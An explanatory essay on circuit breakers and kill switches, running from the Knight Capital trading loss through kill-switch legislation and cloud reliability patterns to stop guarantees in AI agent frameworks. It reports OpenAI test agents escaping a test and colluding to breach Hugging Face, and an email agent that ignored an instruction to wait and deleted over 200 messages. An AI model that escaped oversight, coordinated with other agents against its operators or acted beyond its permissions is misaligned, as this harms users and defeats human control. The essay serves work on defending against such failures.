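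A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting reactivated Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders.

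At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and lagged during heavy trading.

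Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to respond to the setting on those servers too.

People noticed something was wrong when the market opened, and the delay came in halting it, whereas in many outages detection takes most of the time. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff may have been able to stop the router from the start, but they tried to understand the fault first.

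### Which limit would have tripped, and when

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, over the 45 minutes. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its gross position was $6.65 billion and had grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second.

The table uses these figures to estimate when different limits would have halted the router. Only the first limit is Knight's own, and the others are invented for comparison. The loss estimates assume that each dollar of position lost as much as it did in the end. This probably overstates the early losses, since a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

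| Limit | Time to trip | Gross position by then | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million gross position in the account | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Shares traded exceed a customer's order of 1,000 shares | 1.4 seconds | $3.5 million | $0.25 million |
| $100 million gross position for the whole firm | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| 1,000 trades for one customer order | 2 minutes 23 seconds | $350 million | $24 million |
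| $100 million net position for the whole firm | 12 minutes 51 seconds | $1.9 billion | $131 million |

Knight had set the $2 million limit but not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The SEC published only totals for the morning, and trading probably began more slowly than the average because only one server was faulty at first. Even at a tenth of the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about eight seconds. It is unknown how often the limit would have stopped orders on an ordinary day.

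The last row shows that whether a circuit breaker trips depends heavily on the signal it monitors. A net position is shares bought minus shares sold. Knight's software was buying and selling on a vast scale, so the two largely cancelled out, and a net limit of $500 million would never have tripped.

Comparing the shares traded with the customer's order is probably the best of these signals, because any trade beyond the order is an error and no one has to guess what counts as a large position. The SEC said that one of the controls Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router.

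Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders that set off the fault were of this type.

### The duties on trading firms

The law already required Knight to prevent this. The SEC adopted its market-access rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

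Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere. Yet it knew how to build a circuit breaker, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached their loss limits.

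Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost that much every 70 seconds or so, on average, during the incident, so the penalty probably added little to a firm's reasons for caution. The SEC's findings may have mattered more, as guidance. The law firm WilmerHale concluded from them, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

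The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more detailed. Since January 2018 it has required investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. This kill switch alone would have done little for Knight, because it cannot undo completed trades or stop a running router from sending new orders. The standard also requires a circuit breaker that disables the firm's system after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This would have been well suited to Knight's fault, provided the firm had set a sensible number.

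### Carrying the duty over to AI

Lawmakers are writing similar duties for AI, though with more emphasis on kill switches than on automatic limits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to let the person overseeing the system halt it in a safe state. Whether the duty applies depends on what the system is used for, so an agent that writes software or pays invoices is not automatically covered. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

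The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely.

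The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behavior counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An incident also counts if an AI system interferes with a shutdown, conceals its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

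The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers supported the bill by citing a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that breach, because the agents had broken out of the test and the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment.

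Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). UK legislators rejected an amendment on the same subject.

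California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his position on shutdown requirements. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026 he signed an executive order that, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explained, gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law but did not itself require a kill switch. Under the resulting proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that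 the state's power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act.

Legislation will probably have to wait for the new governor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January and has promised to write "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order so state agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought a special session before January was unlikely.

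Advice from federal agencies covers the testing that the House bill leaves out. On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* includes mechanisms to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity in its list of these practices. Operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Such a policy would have been useful at Knight, whose staff relied on a monitoring tool that had fallen behind.

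| Measure | Who is bound | What must be stoppable | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system, by the person overseeing it | Enacted, but the duty is postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies offering the costliest models | The model, all access to it, or single accounts | House bill, not passed |
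| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models in the US | The model, by its developer | Senate bill, fast-track attempt blocked |
| California recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | The model, by its developer or on the state's order | Not law; bills drafted |
| NIST–NSA–CISA practices | Nobody; aimed at those training or testing agents | The agent's activity | Published, voluntary |

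None of the three American legislative proposals clearly requires an automatic halt at a measured threshold, which is what Knight most needed. At Knight's average rate of loss, the damage would have reached the House bill's $100 million mark in just under ten minutes. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have had to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. A government kill switch could therefore deal only with failures that last much longer or become apparent before the damage is done.

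### The dispute over general shutdowns

Critics object that a general shutdown halts working services along with the faulty one. Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. TechRepublic raised the problem of how businesses that depend on the models would keep running. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organizations that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

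Supporters can reply that the law could require narrower stops, as the American proposals already do in part. Under the House bill, companies must be able to suspend one account without affecting the others. The department writing the detailed rules must also consider slowing the model down, removing a single capability, and switching to a backup or an earlier version of the model. California's report recommends the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

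This answers much of the objection, but Knight didn't know enough to choose a narrow stop. The narrowest effective one would have been to disconnect the eighth server and leave the other seven working. Nobody at Knight knew that the eighth server was the problem, and when engineers intervened selectively, they did so on the other seven. Stopping the whole router would have interrupted about 1% of US share trading, or somewhat more, but would have required no diagnosis. A narrow stop is better when the source of the fault is known. Otherwise, it seems safer to stop more and restore each part once it is shown to work, as long as the interruption does little harm. That condition is easier to meet for a broker, whose customers can trade elsewhere, than for an AI model that a hospital or power company relies on.

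A late shutdown can still limit the loss while a process is running, which partly answers the other complaint, that shutdowns come too late. If Knight had disconnected its router after 20 minutes, it would have avoided roughly $256 million of the loss. But a company can stop only the computers it controls, so once an agent has copied a model elsewhere, switching off the original no longer ends the incident. This is presumably why the federal practices single out the channels through which an agent could copy a model.

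California's proposal would allow earlier action than the House bill, because the state could order a halt before any incident if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. But officials have to know about the danger, and recent notice has been slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. It also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The House bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. California's experts want to cut the state's own deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but neither deadline helps if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

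Earlier intervention also means more false trips, so the rules for ending a shutdown matter. Under the House bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force for the five days allowed for a decision. The bill sets no condition for lifting it. California's report recommends ending an order once the imminent danger has passed and letting developers ask a court to suspend it sooner. Under the federal practices, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

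Testing the stop beforehand would address part of both complaints. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that buyers demand a "stand-down drill", in which they order agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access to other systems and are doing nothing. The drill should cover agents working as a group, because in the Hugging Face incident about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping one agent would have left hundreds running. Withdrawing the whole group's access to its tools could have halted the attack without shutting down the model for anyone else.

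## Circuit breakers in cloud software

A large website consists of many programs, called services, that send each other requests, or calls, over a network. A circuit breaker in cloud software controls only the calls from one service to another, so it stops much less than a general shutdown would. Michael Nygard popularized the design in *Release It!* (2007), and Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) includes a short program that implements it.

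A breaker protects the calling service as well as the one it calls. Suppose a web server can handle 200 requests at once and makes 100 calls a second to a payment service. If the payment service hangs and each call waits 30 seconds, the server reaches its limit within two seconds. It then can't load any page, including those that don't involve payments.

### The three states

A breaker is always closed, open or half-open. The names come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current. A closed breaker lets calls through and counts the failures. Once the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens and refuses every call at once, so the caller doesn't wait. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if one fails. This simple version sends a single test call:

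```
state = CLOSED
failures = 0

call(request):
    if state == OPEN:
        if now - opened_at < WAITING_TIME:
            return error immediately
        state = HALF_OPEN

    result = send request, with a time limit

    if result is a success:
        state = CLOSED
        failures = 0
    else:
        failures = failures + 1
        if state == HALF_OPEN or failures >= THRESHOLD:
            state = OPEN
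            opened_at = now
    return result
```

If the web server times out each payment call after one second and the threshold is five failures, the breaker opens just over a second after the payment service hangs, with about half the slots still free. With a 30-second timeout, the breaker would open too late, because the slots run out 28 seconds before the first call fails. Fowler suggests giving such calls a limited pool of slots and tripping the breaker when the pool runs out.

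Each success in this version resets the count, so the breaker trips only after five failures in a row. That works when a service is completely down. But if one call in five fails at random, five failures in a row occur only about once in 3,900 calls. Fowler suggests a threshold based on the failure rate, such as 50%. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a version that counts failures within a fixed period and closes only after several test calls in a row succeed.

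### Retry storms

Services often repeat a failed call because many faults are brief. If one call in ten fails at random, three tries reduce the failures to one in a thousand. But if calls fail because the receiving service is overloaded, each repeat adds to the overload.

Retries multiply when services call one another in layers. Suppose a web server calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which queries a database, and each of the three tries a failing call three times. The stock service queries the database three times for each call it receives. The order service calls the stock service three times, making nine queries, and the web server calls the order service three times, making 27 queries for one customer's request. With five layers, the load on the database rises 243-fold, according to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*.

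A breaker in front of the database would stop most of this, because it counts failures across all customers and refuses further queries once it opens. Amazon usually retries in only one layer, which would limit the 27 queries to three.

An overload can also spread to healthy machines. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how one server's failure increases the load on the rest and makes them more likely to fail. If four servers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other three would have to run at 107%. Something similar happened in London on 20 October 2026, when a Google data center lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reported that work redirected from there used up the available capacity in neighboring zones.

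### Overloads that outlive their cause

Some overloads continue after the fault that caused them ends. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a single explanation for these failures. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 queries a second and normally receives 600, and its callers try each failing query three times. A brief fault makes every query fail, so the load rises to 1,800 a second. When the fault ends, the database is still overloaded. Many of its answers arrive after the callers have given up and tried again, so much of its work is wasted.

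Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, calculate the load below which a system will always recover once the fault is gone:

safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity)

If a database can handle 1,000 queries a second and retries can triple the load, the safe load is about 333 queries a second, assuming the overload doesn't also reduce the database's capacity. Operators usually accept the risk of running above this level, since staying below it would leave two thirds of the capacity idle.

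Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 outages that fitted the pattern, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 outages came from 11 organizations and included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of them, and outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common. Some reports gave too little detail for a firm classification. The researchers also searched specifically for this pattern, so their results can't show what share of all outages are metastable.

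An overload can persist even without retries. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes a network link that stayed overloaded while the links beside it were idle, until engineers drained the traffic or changed the rule that assigned traffic to links.

Engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55% of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied, but returning the load to normal is not always enough to end an outage. At Twitter, a test at peak load created a backlog of requests that filled one service's memory, and clearing memory slowed the service further. Engineers reduced the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the share of successful requests was still falling. It stayed below target until they restarted the service.

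An open breaker cuts the load to almost nothing, but a careless reset can bring the overload back. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. The system can handle 3,000 because a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database and the breaker opens. The next test call will probably succeed because the database is now idle. If the breaker then closes fully, close to 3,000 requests a second reach the database again. The breaker may keep switching between open and closed unless traffic returns slowly enough for the cache to refill.

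### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a 15-hour outage at AWS disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a fault in the automatic system that maintained the internet address of its DynamoDB database service. One copy of a program applied an outdated address plan, and a second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which left the address record empty. New connections to the database failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m.

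The next stage of the outage fits the definition of a metastable failure. AWS starts new virtual machines only on physical servers that hold a current "lease" from a management system, and that system needed the database to renew the leases. Leases had been expiring since the outage began. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting the management servers, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. This second failure lasted three hours, longer than the database fault that caused it.

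An automatic safeguard then removed working capacity. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, depend on regular health checks and stop using any machine that fails one. New virtual machines were entering service before they had received their network settings, so checks failed even where the machines behind the load balancer were healthy. The results alternated between failing and healthy, so the safeguard kept removing machines and putting them back. This extra work delayed the health checks, and the delays triggered a broader response that took capacity out of service across whole zones (groups of data centers).

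These were false trips, and each made further ones more likely. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. In the meantime, people who phoned companies using Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence.

AWS afterwards announced a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Suppose a website needs 100 servers and has 45 in each of three zones. If false alarms remove two zones, 45 servers remain and 55% of requests fail. With a limit of one zone, 90 servers remain and 10% of requests fail. Even if two zones really are down, the limit does little harm here. Half the traffic goes to a failed zone, but the 45 working servers still receive as much as they can handle. The limit would do more harm if each zone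 had enough servers for the whole load, because half the requests would then fail unnecessarily.

Google also had trouble with a restart, on 12 June 2025. According to its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, a policy update with blank fields crashed the software that checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The faulty code had a kill switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some large regions, copies of the software restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, while engineers limited the number of restarts. The software lacked random delays between attempts, which would have spread out the load.

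Google promised to make the software "fail open", meaning that requests go through if the check breaks. (An open circuit breaker, by contrast, blocks requests.) Failing open seems reasonable for a check on usage quotas, but would be risky for one that keeps intruders out.

### Objections to the pattern

*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists reliability subsystems, which engineers add to prevent outages, among the unavoidable contributors to outages. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), Brooker, an engineer at AWS, warns that circuit breakers turn partial failures into complete ones, even though large systems are designed to fail partially.

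Suppose a database keeps customers A–H on one machine, I–R on a second and S–Z on a third. The first machine receives 60% of the calls and is so overloaded that it fails all of them. A breaker covering the whole database with a 50% threshold would open and block calls to all three machines, raising the failure rate from 60% to 100%. With a 70% threshold, the breaker would stay closed and the overloaded machine would keep receiving calls.

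One option is to use a separate breaker for each machine. But the caller would have to know how the database divides its data, and Brooker argues that callers mostly shouldn't. The database could identify the overloaded machine in its error messages, but callers would then depend on the database's internal layout.

Smaller scopes are easier to apply to software changes. After two global outages in late 2025, the network company Cloudflare stopped sending most configuration changes to its entire network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company now releases these changes gradually while software monitors the network's health and reverses any that cause trouble. A false trip delays one update, and a correct trip can stop a bad update before it reaches everyone.

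Another reply is to restrict only the retries, so that every customer's first attempt is still sent. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) compares two ways to do this in a simulation with 100 callers. The first gives each caller a breaker that stops its retries when too many calls fail. The second gives each caller a supply of tokens, which retries use up and successful calls replenish. If each success adds enough tokens for a tenth of a retry, retries can add only about 10% to the load in the long run, whereas three retries per call with no other limit can quadruple it.

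The breakers tripped at about half the intended failure rate because each caller tracked only its own calls. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the threshold is 20%. A caller that checks its last ten calls has a 26% chance of finding at least two failures, while one that checks its last thousand will almost never find 200. Dividing the same traffic among more callers made the breakers trip even earlier, whereas the token budgets ran down too slowly. The simulation did not include overload, so it can't show which method would end a retry storm sooner.

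AWS has used token budgets to limit retries in its software for developers since 2016. In 2026 it increased the number of tokens each retry after a brief fault uses from 5 to 14 and announced that this would become the default in November. A budget of 500 tokens now allows 35 such retries instead of 100.

Testing is a further problem. Amazon Builders' Library warns that a breaker gives a system a second mode of behavior that is difficult to test and can add considerably to recovery time. The range between safe and unsafe conditions can also be very narrow. Huang and colleagues briefly cut the processor time available to a database whose callers retried failed requests:

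| Cut in processor time | Duration | Normal load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 requests a second | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. A team that had tested only the 78% cut would have wrongly concluded that its system was safe.

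*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. Engineers can also throttle gradually instead of switching suddenly between two modes. After the 2025 outage, AWS said it would limit incoming work in one of its systems based on queue length. A limit like this takes effect a little on any busy day, so engineers can see how it behaves before an emergency.

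### Failures that return no error

The standard pattern assumes that a failing service returns errors or responds slowly. During the AWS outage, an account-checking system instead returned invalid data. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass that system if it failed to respond successfully, but the invalid data still counted as a response, so the bypass did not start. Customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours.

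A similar failure to trip occurred during the power failure in London. The controller for the backup generators checked for voltage on two supply lines. One line had failed, and engineers had disconnected the other for repairs, but it was still live on the far side of the break. The controller detected that voltage, so it never started the generators. The same reading blocked the staff's attempt to switch the supply remotely, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

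An AI agent can fail this way too. An agent stuck in a loop will eventually reach its step limit, if it has one, but an agent that is confidently wrong returns a well-formed answer on time. If it pays a forged invoice and reports success, a standard breaker resets its failure count to zero. Catching the error requires a check on the work itself, such as the comparison of shares ordered with shares traded that Knight lacked.

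## Step limits, budgets and stop commands for AI agents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an AI agent to sort her e-mail. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that can work for its user around the clock. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 e-mails without asking. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

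Her instruction to wait was only text in the agent's context, the record of messages and results that the model reads before each step. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so agent software compacts a long context by replacing older parts with a summary. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction. OpenAI reported in July that its models had become worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and that training had improved this. A limit in the software around the model still works when the model loses an instruction, which can happen even to a well-trained model.

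Agent software offers several such limits. Caps on steps, time, spending and repeated calls are circuit breakers. An approval pause holds certain kinds of action until a person approves or rejects them, and cancellation is a kill switch. The table gives estimates of what each would have done for Yue.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Likely effect on the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The number of times the agent has gone round its loop | Uncertain, because one step can delete many e-mails |
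| Time limit | The minutes since the task began | Helpful only if shorter than Yue's run to the computer |
| Spending limit | The cost of using the model | Small, because deleting e-mail is cheap |
| Cap on repeated calls | The number of e-mails deleted | Halts after the chosen number, such as 10 |
| Approval pause | Any request to delete | Halts before the first deletion |
| Cancellation | An order from Yue | Limits the loss if it works from her phone |

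The cap on repeated calls and the approval pause work best here because they respond to deletions, which were the harm. The approval pause would have saved every e-mail if Yue had read the request before approving it. That might not have happened, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through. A cap of 10 would have allowed 10 e-mails to be deleted but would not have depended on anyone paying attention.

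### Loops that no limit covers

Most developers build agents from frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code. LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK all provide a cap on steps or turns, but developers can leave it out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong part of the program. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that no limit would end and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects.

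Their scanner reads a project's code without running it. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents, because each framework writes these differently. It then looks for feedback paths, where the result of one step leads back to an earlier step. If a path repeats something costly or keeps adding to the agent's memory, the scanner checks whether a fixed limit covers it. The scan produced 340 candidates, which an AI model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers checked the 74 by hand and rejected six because their limits were elsewhere in the code or in a framework's defaults.

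A loop can have an exit condition but no limit on how many times it runs. Hou and colleagues' main example comes from Bisheng, a project whose code for the Moonshot model calls the model again each time it requests a web search. Each round adds to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches, which normally happens but isn't guaranteed.

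This loop also runs inside what the rest of the program treats as a single call to the model. A cap on the agent's steps would therefore count the whole loop as one step and could not trip until the loop ended by itself.

The opposite mistake is to limit an inner loop but not the outer one. Suppose a writing agent may take 10 steps per draft, and a reviewing agent sends back any draft it finds unsatisfactory. The count restarts with each draft, so after 50 drafts the writer may have taken 500 steps without exceeding its limit. The developer needs to cap the number of drafts or the total steps of both agents, because those counts don't restart with each draft.

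Loops like Bisheng's also become more expensive as they run. Suppose each round adds 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for) and the program resends everything so far. Ten rounds then use 55,000 tokens, and 100 rounds use just over 5 million. Without a discount for repeated text, the 100 rounds cost about 92 times as much as the ten. A spending limit would stop such a loop earlier than a step limit based on the cost of the early rounds.

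Unlimited retries after an error were the most common fault, with 17 cases, followed by repeated tool calls with 16 and conversations between agents with 14. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until it receives one it can read, and discards the error after each failed attempt. A virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers responds to an empty answer by asking for "a real output", with no limit on retries.

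The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned. The true share is probably higher, because a check of alerts from two other methods turned up seven loops that the scanner had missed. The scanner also cannot detect an agent that makes no progress while doing something slightly different each time. But although Hou and colleagues found loops that could run without end, they did not show that any had done so, and a model will usually produce a readable plan within a few tries. The repair is also simple, since a counter is enough.

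Choosing a step limit is hard because the limit stops an agent halfway through a long job just as it stops a stuck one. A cap that suited short tasks will wrongly stop more agents as they take on longer ones. Repeated identical calls with identical results are a more specific sign that an agent is stuck, but an agent that checks every minute whether a test has finished will also produce them.

### What a stop is supposed to guarantee

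A limit that trips, or a person who presses stop, still depends on the software to halt the agent's actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, set out four guarantees that users reasonably expect:

1. After a pause for approval, no action subject to the pause takes place until someone decides.
2. A rejected action never takes place.
3. When the run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
4. Once the user learns that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, it takes no further action.

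Khan tested six frameworks with small programs without an AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program recorded when an action happened relative to the pause, the cancellation or the deadline. Every framework broke at least one guarantee.

| Failure | What happens | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Leak during a pause | A parallel branch acts while the run waits for approval | All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action |
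| Repeat on resuming | The agent redoes an action it took before the pause | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, but not three others |
| Action after cancellation | A tool finishes its work after the user sees the run as cancelled | All six, in at least one setup |
| Action after a timeout | A tool finishes its work after the software reports a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

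In CrewAI, the sixth framework, human review comes only after a tool has run, so there is no approval pause during which an action could run anyway. When a deadline passed, CrewAI kept the caller waiting until the action had completed, and only then reported the timeout.

The leak occurs because frameworks run independent branches of a task in parallel to save time. Suppose an agent is closing a customer's account. It plans to delete the customer's data and send a farewell e-mail in the same step, and the developer has set the deletion to pause for approval. The framework suspends the deletion branch, but the e-mail branch continues. If the reviewer then rejects the deletion, the customer has already been told that the account is closed.

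A quick decision would not stop the other branches of the current step, because the framework finishes them before it returns control to the part of the program that could accept the decision. Khan confirmed this on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran during it, while none of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the decision ran before the pause ended.

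A framework's developers could answer that the pause applied to only one branch and the others were free to continue. Khan leaves open whether the behavior is a fault or a design choice, but points out that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole run. Developers who read it that way would unknowingly build an agent whose other branches can keep running during a pause.

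LangGraph resumes an interrupted step by running it again from the beginning, so a step that charges a credit card before asking for approval charges it again afterwards. Cancellation fails when a tool is running on a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt. The framework stops waiting for the tool and reports the run as cancelled, but the tool keeps running. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids part of this problem by not setting its own time limit on such tools.

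### How often the leak matters

To test whether real models trigger the leak, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. The leak occurred whenever a model requested the actions together, so the differences reflect how each model plans.

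These figures don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Khan used three tasks known to provoke the pattern. On a set of customer-service tasks from another source, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. But when a task called for two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models have replaced those in the study and may plan differently, so a framework that relies on a model to do things in order could become less safe after a routine update.

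Khan also found 13 public reports of related faults in three projects. Some described repeated work or tools that kept running after cancellation, but none described an action that went through during an approval pause. Users may not notice such actions, since someone who rejects a deletion has little reason to check what else happened in the meantime.

### A gate outside the agent

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. It remembers which runs someone has cancelled and which actions it has already released or refused. Its rule is short:

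```
request(run, action):
    if the run is cancelled:              refuse
    if it released this action before:    refuse as a duplicate
    if a person rejected this action:     refuse
    if the action needs approval:         hold until a person decides
    otherwise:                            release
```

The order of the lines matters. The first line stops a tool that is still running after a cancellation when it tries to act, and the second stops a step that runs again after a pause. In the account example, the fourth line holds the farewell e-mail if the developer has marked it as needing approval, whatever the framework's branches are doing. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured on the six frameworks. With it in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and each change took about a millisecond longer.

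All of this holds only if every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act unchecked. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, which is inconvenient but harmless. Tools that act by writing to shared files need a separate restriction.

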